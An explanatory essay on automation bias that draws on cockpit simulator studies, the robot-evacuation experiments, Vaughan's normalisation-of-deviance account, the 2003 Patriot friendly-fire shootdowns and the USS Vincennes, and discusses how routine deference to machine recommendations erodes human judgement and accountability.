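# How machine decisions become routine in targeting, surgery and logistics, and what happens to human judgement and accountability

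## What automation bias is and how machine decisions become routine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first measured it among pilots in simulated cockpits, and the term is now also used in writing about medicine, courts and war. These fields do very different work but divide it similarly, with software making a proposal and a person approving it or carrying it out.

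An intelligence analyst reviews a list of people whom software has ranked by how likely each is to belong to an armed group, and approves or deletes each name before the list goes to strike planners. A surgeon watches a screen that shows the tip of a drill against a scan of the patient's spine, and drills where the scan shows the bone. A warehouse worker reads a shelf number off a handheld scanner, walks there, picks up the item and reads the next number. All three could refuse, but how much that matters in practice depends on how often people go along with a machine that is wrong, how often they reject one that is right, and who is held accountable for the harm.

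### Machines that recommend and machines that act

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or flags, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous system selects and carries out an action without a person approving it. Human oversight means that a person can check, stop or override a machine's decision, and either type of system can have it.

The difference between the two types depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose an analyst has twenty seconds for each name, but the file behind each name takes ten minutes to read. The analyst cannot base approvals on the files, so the approved list is nearly the same as the one the software produced. Approving machine output without an examination that could change the result is called rubber-stamping. Software that officially only recommends names then in effect chooses them, and the human review adds only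 a short delay.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues against calling every such case automation bias. Its example is Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved its output after only a few seconds in some cases. If the operators had no reasonable chance to verify a name, the paper argues, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not from operator bias. The distinction matters for blame because whoever set a twenty-second limit on checking is responsible for it, not the operator.

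More human control is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle while the pilot watches and remains responsible. Manual correction makes a crash more likely.

### Errors in both directions

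Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong machine output, as when a surgeon drills where a misaligned display shows bone. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot using autopilot overlooks a slow loss of altitude that the altimeter shows. Complacency is a closely related problem, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

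According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an operator's mistake counts as automation bias only if the operator had access to information that someone with the right training could, with proper effort, have recognised as contradicting the machine. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction when every instrument agrees with it is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak if the operator never looks at the contradictory evidence, and strong if the operator looks at it, sees the conflict and follows the machine anyway.

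The opposite error to automation bias is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is right, or better than the alternative. Psychologists have documented it among people who have just watched an algorithm make a mistake. Calibrated reliance avoids both errors by following a machine when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong.

Measuring whether people rely on a machine's advice in the right cases takes two rates, the share of wrong advice they accept and the share of right advice they reject. Either rate alone is not enough, because a person can score perfectly on one of them without exercising any judgement, by accepting all advice or rejecting all of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that how much people say they trust a system does not show whether they rely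 on it in the right cases.

Overall scores can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They were scored on how often they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. Participants scored 61.8% with plain advice and 66.9% when the display also broke the advice down by type of input and explained it. This increase doesn't show better judgement, because the richer display only made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

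Most experiments ask for a first answer, then show the machine's advice, then allow a revision. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. Workplaces seldom collect a first answer, which makes field evidence harder to interpret. But by Raees and Papangelis's count, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who are poor stand-ins for surgeons and targeting officers.

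Not all the results show deference. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, while the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when more than one AI agreed on the same wrong answer. People can also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* (2026), who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases without one.

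### When a better machine gives worse results

Machine accuracy and human checking together determine how many errors get through. In an invented example, an office uses software to recommend approving or refusing 1,000 applications a month, and a clerk reviews every recommendation. If the software makes N recommendations with accuracy a, N(1−a) of them are wrong. If the clerk catches a share c of those errors, N(1−a)(1−c) get through.

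Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions with 90% accuracy, and a clerk catches 60% of its errors. Then 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40 errors get through. If the office buys a version that is 95% accurate and the clerk stays equally alert, the number falls to 20. But the clerk now sees errors half as often, and may start to skim.

| Machine accuracy (a) | Machine errors | Share caught (c) | Errors that get through |
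|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 95% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 95% | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 99% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The better machine gives worse results once the clerk catches fewer than 20% of its errors. More generally, the total rises whenever the share of errors that the clerk misses grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. There is a limit to this, which the last row shows. Above 96% accuracy the machine makes fewer than 40 errors in all, so even a clerk who checks nothing cannot bring back the old total. The danger lies with machines that are good enough to relax people and not yet good enough to work alone. (The formula also counts all errors alike, which may do for parking permits but hardly for a list of people to kill.)

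It leaves out wrong rejections as well. Suppose the clerk performs like the experts in *EduPanel*, objecting to 44% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. With the 90% machine, the clerk objects to 44 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones, so two objections in three are mistaken. With the 95% machine, the clerk objects to 22 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones, so about four in five are mistaken. The clerk's skill has not changed, but a manager who reads the monthly figures will see someone who is usually wrong to disagree with the computer.

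People may check a machine's recommendations less as the machine improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so the candidates' true test scores were available. Recruiters were randomly given no AI, an AI with about 75% accuracy, one with about 85%, or a perfect one, and they knew which they had. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, followed its recommendations more often, and judged the candidates less accurately.

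The gap in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but weaker on the yes-or-no decisions alone, so the result is only suggestive. It also doesn't support doing without AI, because recruiters with AI did better on average than those without it, and those with the perfect AI did best.

Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a model in which careful reading takes effort. A recruiter reads closely only when the recommendation is likely enough to be wrong to justify that effort, which happens less often with a more accurate machine. In this model the recruiter behaves sensibly, but the employer gets worse decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the effect. Their independence helped them add the most to the weak AI, but with the perfect AI it amounted to algorithm aversion, and they did worse than novices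 because they kept overruling it.

### How a practice becomes normal

Normalisation is the social process by which a practice once thought exceptional becomes expected and stops needing justification. One clerk's skimming is an individual lapse, but skimming has been normalised once the whole office regards it as the proper way to review.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and developed the best-known account of how this goes wrong, which she called the normalisation of deviance. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but the archives showed that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed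 it. In a passage from her book reproduced in Code7700's *Normalization of Deviance*, she writes that the engineers first identified the damage as a deviation, then reinterpreted it as within the norm, and finally labelled it an acceptable risk.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same process in the loss of Challenger and the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which was destroyed in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. The warning signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Some were weak, since the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Others became routine, and their frequency suggested that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return confirmed the belief that the flaw was harmless. The engineers worked in what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets left no room to study ambiguous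 problems fully. There was also what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which senior reviewers depended on the project groups' own analyses and so ratified them.

Vaughan was writing about spacecraft, so applying her account to machine advice is an analogy, though it seems a good one. Approving a machine's recommendation and hearing no complaint can reassure people in the way a safe return reassured NASA. In one respect, the office or the targeting cell is worse placed than NASA to find its mistakes, because engineers could at least examine the seals after a flight. A wrongly refused applicant may go away, and nobody may ever establish who a man killed in a strike was.

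Normalisation can also be the right response to a reliable machine, as on the aircraft carrier, but two signs can suggest that it has become a problem. The first is that checks get shorter. The second is deskilling, which means that fewer staff can do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. Vaughan describes something similar at NASA, where the safety staff shrank and lost skills as contractors took over more of the oversight.

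The machine's output also becomes the default, and only people who depart from it must justify their decision in writing. Finally, blame shifts so that overriding the machine becomes riskier than following it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. They also cite American doctors who fear they will be marked as overprescribers, and perhaps lose their licences, if they prescribe against NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from opioids. These people defer to the machine to protect themselves, not because they trust it too much.

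Evidence against harmful normalisation would have to address these signs directly. Short checks prove little on their own, since practised readers are quick. If an organisation plants known errors and its staff catch as many as before in less time, their speed comes from skill rather than carelessness. Staff who still perform well on days without the machine have kept their ability. Harmful normalisation would also be less likely if staff overrode the machine mostly when it was wrong and lost no promotions for overriding it in good faith, or if they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

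### Deference as a moral problem

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference to machines is a moral problem as well as a source of error. They treat weak automation bias as a form of negligence, since the operator should have looked. In strong automation bias, the operator does look, but gives the machine's output more weight than the evidence simply because it came from the machine.

The philosophers argue that people can show automation bias even when they have little confidence in their own judgement, which a sceptic might think makes it reasonable to follow the machine. They give the example of a loan officer who judges a gig worker creditworthy, though without much confidence. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with few gig workers in it, but he follows its high-risk score because the system has generally served him well. That experience is a poor reason to trust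 the system on exactly the kind of case where he knows it to be weak.

They also cite a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The AI label clearly influenced players, although the game does not show how much it should have influenced a sensible player.

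One of the two objections to deference concerns the operator's autonomy. A radiologist who is confident that a nodule looks malignant, but discharges the patient because the software classed it as benign, acts against her own belief. The authors concede that this argument does not apply to operators who are unsure of themselves. They argue that an unsure operator who keeps deferring as the machine's errors accumulate is no longer revising beliefs in light of the evidence, and that institutions that discourage disagreement teach staff to think they are not entitled to decide.

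The other, stronger objection concerns the people whom the decision affects. Armies and hospitals keep a person in the process to weigh the reasons that apply to the particular patient or target. An operator who can say only that the system is usually right has given a reason about the system. That operator has not justified the act to the person who suffers it, and has become a "rubber stamper".

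They also argue that a wrongful death caused by an operator's deference to a machine is morally more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous weapon that was openly given the authority to kill. This is harder to accept, because an operator who usually defers may still stop a gross mistake, and the victim gains nothing from honest delegation. The claim is more convincing as an objection to pretence, since formal approval makes it look as though someone exercised judgement when nobody did.

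Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference to a machine when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonably long time. This exception already covers the catapult launch, and it will cover more tasks as machines improve. The hard case is when a machine is better on average but its operator has good evidence that it is wrong this time. For that case, Jovchevski and colleagues would add friction where time allows, such as prompts that make the operator stop and reflect.

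## The flight-simulator and robot-guide experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from experiments in which volunteers did simplified pilots' tasks at a desktop computer. The researchers decided when the automation would fail and knew the right response each time, so they could count errors more exactly than an airline or a hospital usually can.

### Why a steady machine is harder to watch

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 volunteers three jobs at once. The volunteers kept a simulated aircraft on target by hand, managed its fuel, and watched over an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to catch themselves.

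For some volunteers, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, that share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. When watching the routine was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine was constant.

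A likely reason is that checking the routine takes attention away from flying. People who have checked several times and found nothing wrong have a reason to check less often. They then see fewer of the failures, so the routine seems better than it is. A routine that gets worse every so often interrupts this, because even an occasional check during a bad spell will reveal a failure. People with nothing else to do lose nothing by checking, which fits the result for the single task.

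This differs a little from Dell'Acqua's explanation of the recruiters, which is that people read less closely when the machine is more accurate. The steady group in 1993 included people whose routine was consistently poor, so steadiness seems to matter as well as quality. That is awkward for engineers, who generally want a machine to perform consistently. Planting known errors might have a similar effect to the bad spells without making the machine itself worse.

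### Wrong prompts and correct gauges

The best-known error rates come from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol aligned with a moving circle using a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone.

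Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events on screen and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed at 12 of the 100 events. At six it gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. These were omission errors. At the other six events the aid gave a wrong direction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, a commission error rate of 65%. Only one student followed none of the six, while 23% followed them all. (The discussion in the NASA report puts accuracy on the six events without a prompt at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%.)

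Even so, the aid helped overall. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. The figure of about 6 for unaided students, who had no wrong direction to follow, is their total minus their other scores.

| Type of event | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid works properly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gives no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
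| Aid gives a wrong direction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses across the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 across the 12 where it failed. That is a gain of 0.127 per ordinary event (11.18 ÷ 88) and a loss of 0.516 per failure (6.19 ÷ 12). If the aid fails in a share p of events, it breaks even when 0.127(1−p) = 0.516p, or p ≈ 0.20. So if students kept behaving the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed in more than about one event in five. This calculation counts every event equally, though, and students might well become more careful with an aid that failed so often.

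On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directions by a similar amount. They still followed it when it contradicted gauges that they knew to be correct. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Competition for attention may not be the whole explanation either. Students with the aid found the work just as hard as students without it. They were also not significantly better at tracking the circle, so any attention they saved by checking the gauges less did not visibly improve their flying.

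Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) lists several explanations from Skitka and her colleagues. People prefer the course that takes the least mental effort. They also make less effort when they share a task, and may treat the computer as one more member of the group. And they tend to obey authority, which a computer can seem to have if people think it is smarter than they are. The magazine adds that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself and assume he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. The 1999 experiment can't show which of these explanations matters most.

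Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, during which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. These answers make it harder to defend the shutdowns as caution, even though an airliner can fly with one engine off and a fire may destroy it.

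In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

### Second pilots, training and accountability

Airlines already put two people in the cockpit, so an obvious remedy is to have a second person watch the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a test of this in 2000, with 144 students flying much the same simulated flights. Forty-eight students flew alone and the rest worked in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directions.

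Adding a second person made no significant difference. Across all conditions, crews and solo students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six, far fewer than the pairs actually missed.

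One reason may be that the co-pilots were busy with 75 multiplication problems, which the researchers gave them to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. Only the pilot could press the response buttons. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a distracted colleague than about a second person whose only job is to check. A parallel NASA simulation with real pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it didn't test pilots flying alone for comparison.

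Skitka also reports the effects of training and warnings. Some students were told only that they could check the aid's directions, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. This third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. None of the training reduced omission errors. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every direction, but this had no effect on either kind of error.

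Teaching students about the bias helped, but those who had learned about it still followed 43% of the wrong directions. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the student experiment if "prevent" means eliminate, but the review does not show that training has no effect.

The results for accountability were more mixed. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by the same three researchers, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The kind of accountability matters, because someone judged only on speed has little reason to stop and check.

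Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who felt more accountable, whichever experimental group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same pattern for people who felt accountable for how they used the automation.

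Feeling accountable may make pilots check more carefully, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If the second explanation is right, a new accountability policy will improve checking less than the correlation suggests. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, which would leave an experimenter little room to increase that feeling.

### Following a robot through smoke

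The flight experiments put people in front of instruments. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm to see whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly.

Georgia Tech researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, for the main experiment and smaller follow-ups reported in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

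The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could have left through the doorway they had used to come in, which had exit signs. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

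The figure of 26 out of 26 needs a small correction. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that two other people never left the conference room and that the researchers removed two more from the study. If the two who stayed are counted, 26 of 28 people followed the robot.

Following the robot was less clearly a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and a volunteer could reasonably suppose that an emergency robot would point to a safer way out than a hallway full of smoke. Some participants said they followed it because of the sign on its side. Participants also knew they were in a university study, and the researchers had given them the robot as a guide. The main experiment therefore shows that people still followed the robot after it had performed badly once, but it doesn't show that they would follow it into danger.

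The smaller follow-up studies come closer to showing that. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteers that it had broken down, but they still followed it when the alarm went off. In another, it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Some people still followed it, and most did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter. But these groups were small, and the researchers called the studies exploratory.

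People in computer simulations behaved differently. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 study, describes a later virtual evacuation with remote participants. When the robot led the way to an exit, 75% of participants followed it if it had made no earlier mistake, and 60% if it had. If they also saw a crowd running the other way, the figures fell to 45% and less than 12%. When the robots stayed in place and just pointed the way, only 27% followed, even with no earlier mistake and no crowd.

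The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of a realistic emergency. That could explain why a robot's mistake affected people more in an on-screen simulation than in a smoky corridor, but the two settings differed in many other ways. Wagner also reports mixed results from attempts to confirm simulation findings with physical robots.

In the virtual experiments, a quarter of participants refused to follow a robot that had made no mistakes and was offering to lead them out. In a real fire, refusing could be as dangerous as following a bad robot. Six hours after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, rescuers were still finding people at their desks. Wagner therefore recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures so that people comply. He would deploy them only if their developers have shown that they do no harm, which matters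 more as the robots gain authority.

### How far the results travel

Most of the participants were students, and they had little at stake, since a mistake in the flight simulator damaged nothing. They were also new to the machines. Participants in the 1999 experiment had two five-minute practice runs, and those who followed the robot had spent only a few minutes with it. People who work with a system for years may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop expecting it to fail.

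The false engine fire shows that professional training is not enough to remove the bias. The 2010 review also found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. But shutting down a simulated engine endangers no one, so even the pilot studies don't show what people do when lives depend on their decisions. Later experiments have tested soldiers and doctors on decisions closer to their own work, and several of those with soldiers found more distrust of the machine than deference to it.

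Two features of the 1999 design also limit how far its results apply to ordinary work. The aid failed at 12% of events, far more often than a cockpit system should, and people may check a more reliable system less. The students also had gauges they knew to be perfect. An intelligence analyst or a loan officer usually has to compare the machine's output with evidence that may itself be wrong, so it is harder to tell when following the machine is a bias.

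*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises two older reviews of computer aids. Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that experience and confidence in one's own decision reduce reliance on the machine, while time pressure and heavy workloads increase it. Experienced users still showed automation bias. Lyell and Coiera found the bias in people with only one task, and connected it to how hard the machine's output is to verify.

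This second finding seems to contradict the 1993 experiment, in which people with a single task did very well. The difference may be in how hard the automation was to check. Noticing that an automated routine has missed a simple malfunction takes little thought, while working out whether a recommended diagnosis is right can be demanding even for someone with nothing else to do.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They found that explaining an AI's output may make users more willing to accept the system, but often fails to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

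The review doesn't establish how common the bias is. It searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so it is likely to underrepresent experiments on the rejection of good advice. It also excluded conference papers, including the robot experiment and much other research on how people use computers.

They see the most promise in getting users to check for themselves, because studies have found that people who put more effort into checking accept fewer wrong recommendations. This is compatible with Lyell and Coiera's finding, since a system can make checking easier and still require the user to do it. A reminder alone is unlikely to be enough, because the word "Verify" had no effect on the students in the crew experiment.

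## Weapons that identify targets: Patriot batteries and drones in Ukraine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen from their own side. Both times, the system had falsely reported an incoming missile.

Drone pilots in Ukraine usually choose the target themselves, but radio jamming can cut their link to the drone before it arrives, so software controls some drones in the last seconds of flight.

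### How a Patriot battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. When the radar picks up an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and tries to classify it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, explains that the classification depends on how the object flies, where it came from and whether it keeps to the agreed air routes. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The computer then labels the track as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile, and the operators see a symbol on a screen.

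In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which makes it a decision-support system. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous system under human oversight. Operators can still abort a missile in flight in either mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misclassification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it officially advised crews not to use automatic mode.

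That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army was far too confident in the result afterwards. Officially, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the overall figure below 9%.

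### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, attributes this to very broad programmed criteria, which covered the many such missiles available worldwide and not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it began its descent.

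IFF should have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder did not respond to the encrypted query. The transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. (The inquiry calls this operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters, not firing automatically.) They launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

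The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

This crew may not have shown automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because no evidence available to them contradicted the machine. The symbol, the missing IFF reply and the rules all supported the same conclusion. The crew would have had to wait a little longer for contrary evidence, and they had learned not to wait. Most of the responsibility therefore seems to lie with those who wrote the criteria, designed the training and put the battery into service without its communications equipment.

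The US and British accounts differed in emphasis. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic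 mode. The system fired once a launcher was ready.

The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found an F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In this case nobody decided to shoot at anything. The precaution the Army added after the first accident caused the second, because it worked only if everyone giving orders remembered the current mode.

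An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. He argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

### When trust in the system was misplaced

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three shortfalls behind the incidents. The encrypted form of IFF worked very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown. Air-defence units could not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but not this war.

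By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, and Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false alarms and nine real ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at friendly aircraft nearly a third of the time. If there had been 900 missiles instead of nine, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. In the actual record, two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

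Routinely trusting the same machine can therefore be reasonable in one war and reckless in another. To judge when to rely on it, an operator needs to know how common real targets are as well as how often the software errs, but the symbol on the screen doesn't show either.

Trust in the system also had benefits, since a crew that doubted every alarm might have let a missile through. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no attacking missile caused damage or killed anyone.

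Hawley puts more weight on training. After 1991 the Army trained crews less and staffed the batteries with less experienced people, as if automation had made the job easier. He believes automation made it harder, because the operator now has little to do until something unusual happens and must then understand it at once. A general who asked for his help in 2004 described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

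Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he is hardly neutral. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews learned to trust the system. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He would keep the automatic mode, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot.

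The Army responded by adding incidents like those of 2003 to its training and teaching crews how to question a classification. Hawley doubts that this was enough. He wrote in 2017 that courses were still not substantially longer, that operators still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The USS Vincennes

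Fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval air-defence system in the world. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

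Bode and Watts call this under-trust, in contrast to the over-trust of the Patriot crews. Cox's detailed account in *The Fog of War* (2018) complicates the contrast. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that fighters also used. The ship picked up a military IFF signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and an operator attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for a scheduled flight but missed it, partly because of the delay, a change of time zone and the dark room.

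By the time Captain Will Rogers asked about track 4474, the computer had merged the airliner's track with one from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, under the number 4131. It had given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier far away. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, not the airliner. The ship's own radar showed 4131 climbing and sending only a civilian signal. Rogers had under five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he fired two missiles.

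The official review did not settle how the altitude error arose. In his endorsement, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it the most puzzling mistake, but doubted that it was decisive, given the gun battle, the unanswered radio warnings and the lack of time. He also noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people still had to judge this.

That makes the Vincennes a poor example of algorithm aversion. Aegis made no recommendation about what the aircraft was, so there was none for the crew to reject. They already believed it was an F-14 and interpreted confusing displays to fit that belief. The case does show that leaving identification to people does not guarantee safety. It also suggests a modest remedy, which the chairman proposed, of adding a display that indicates whether a contact is ascending or descending.

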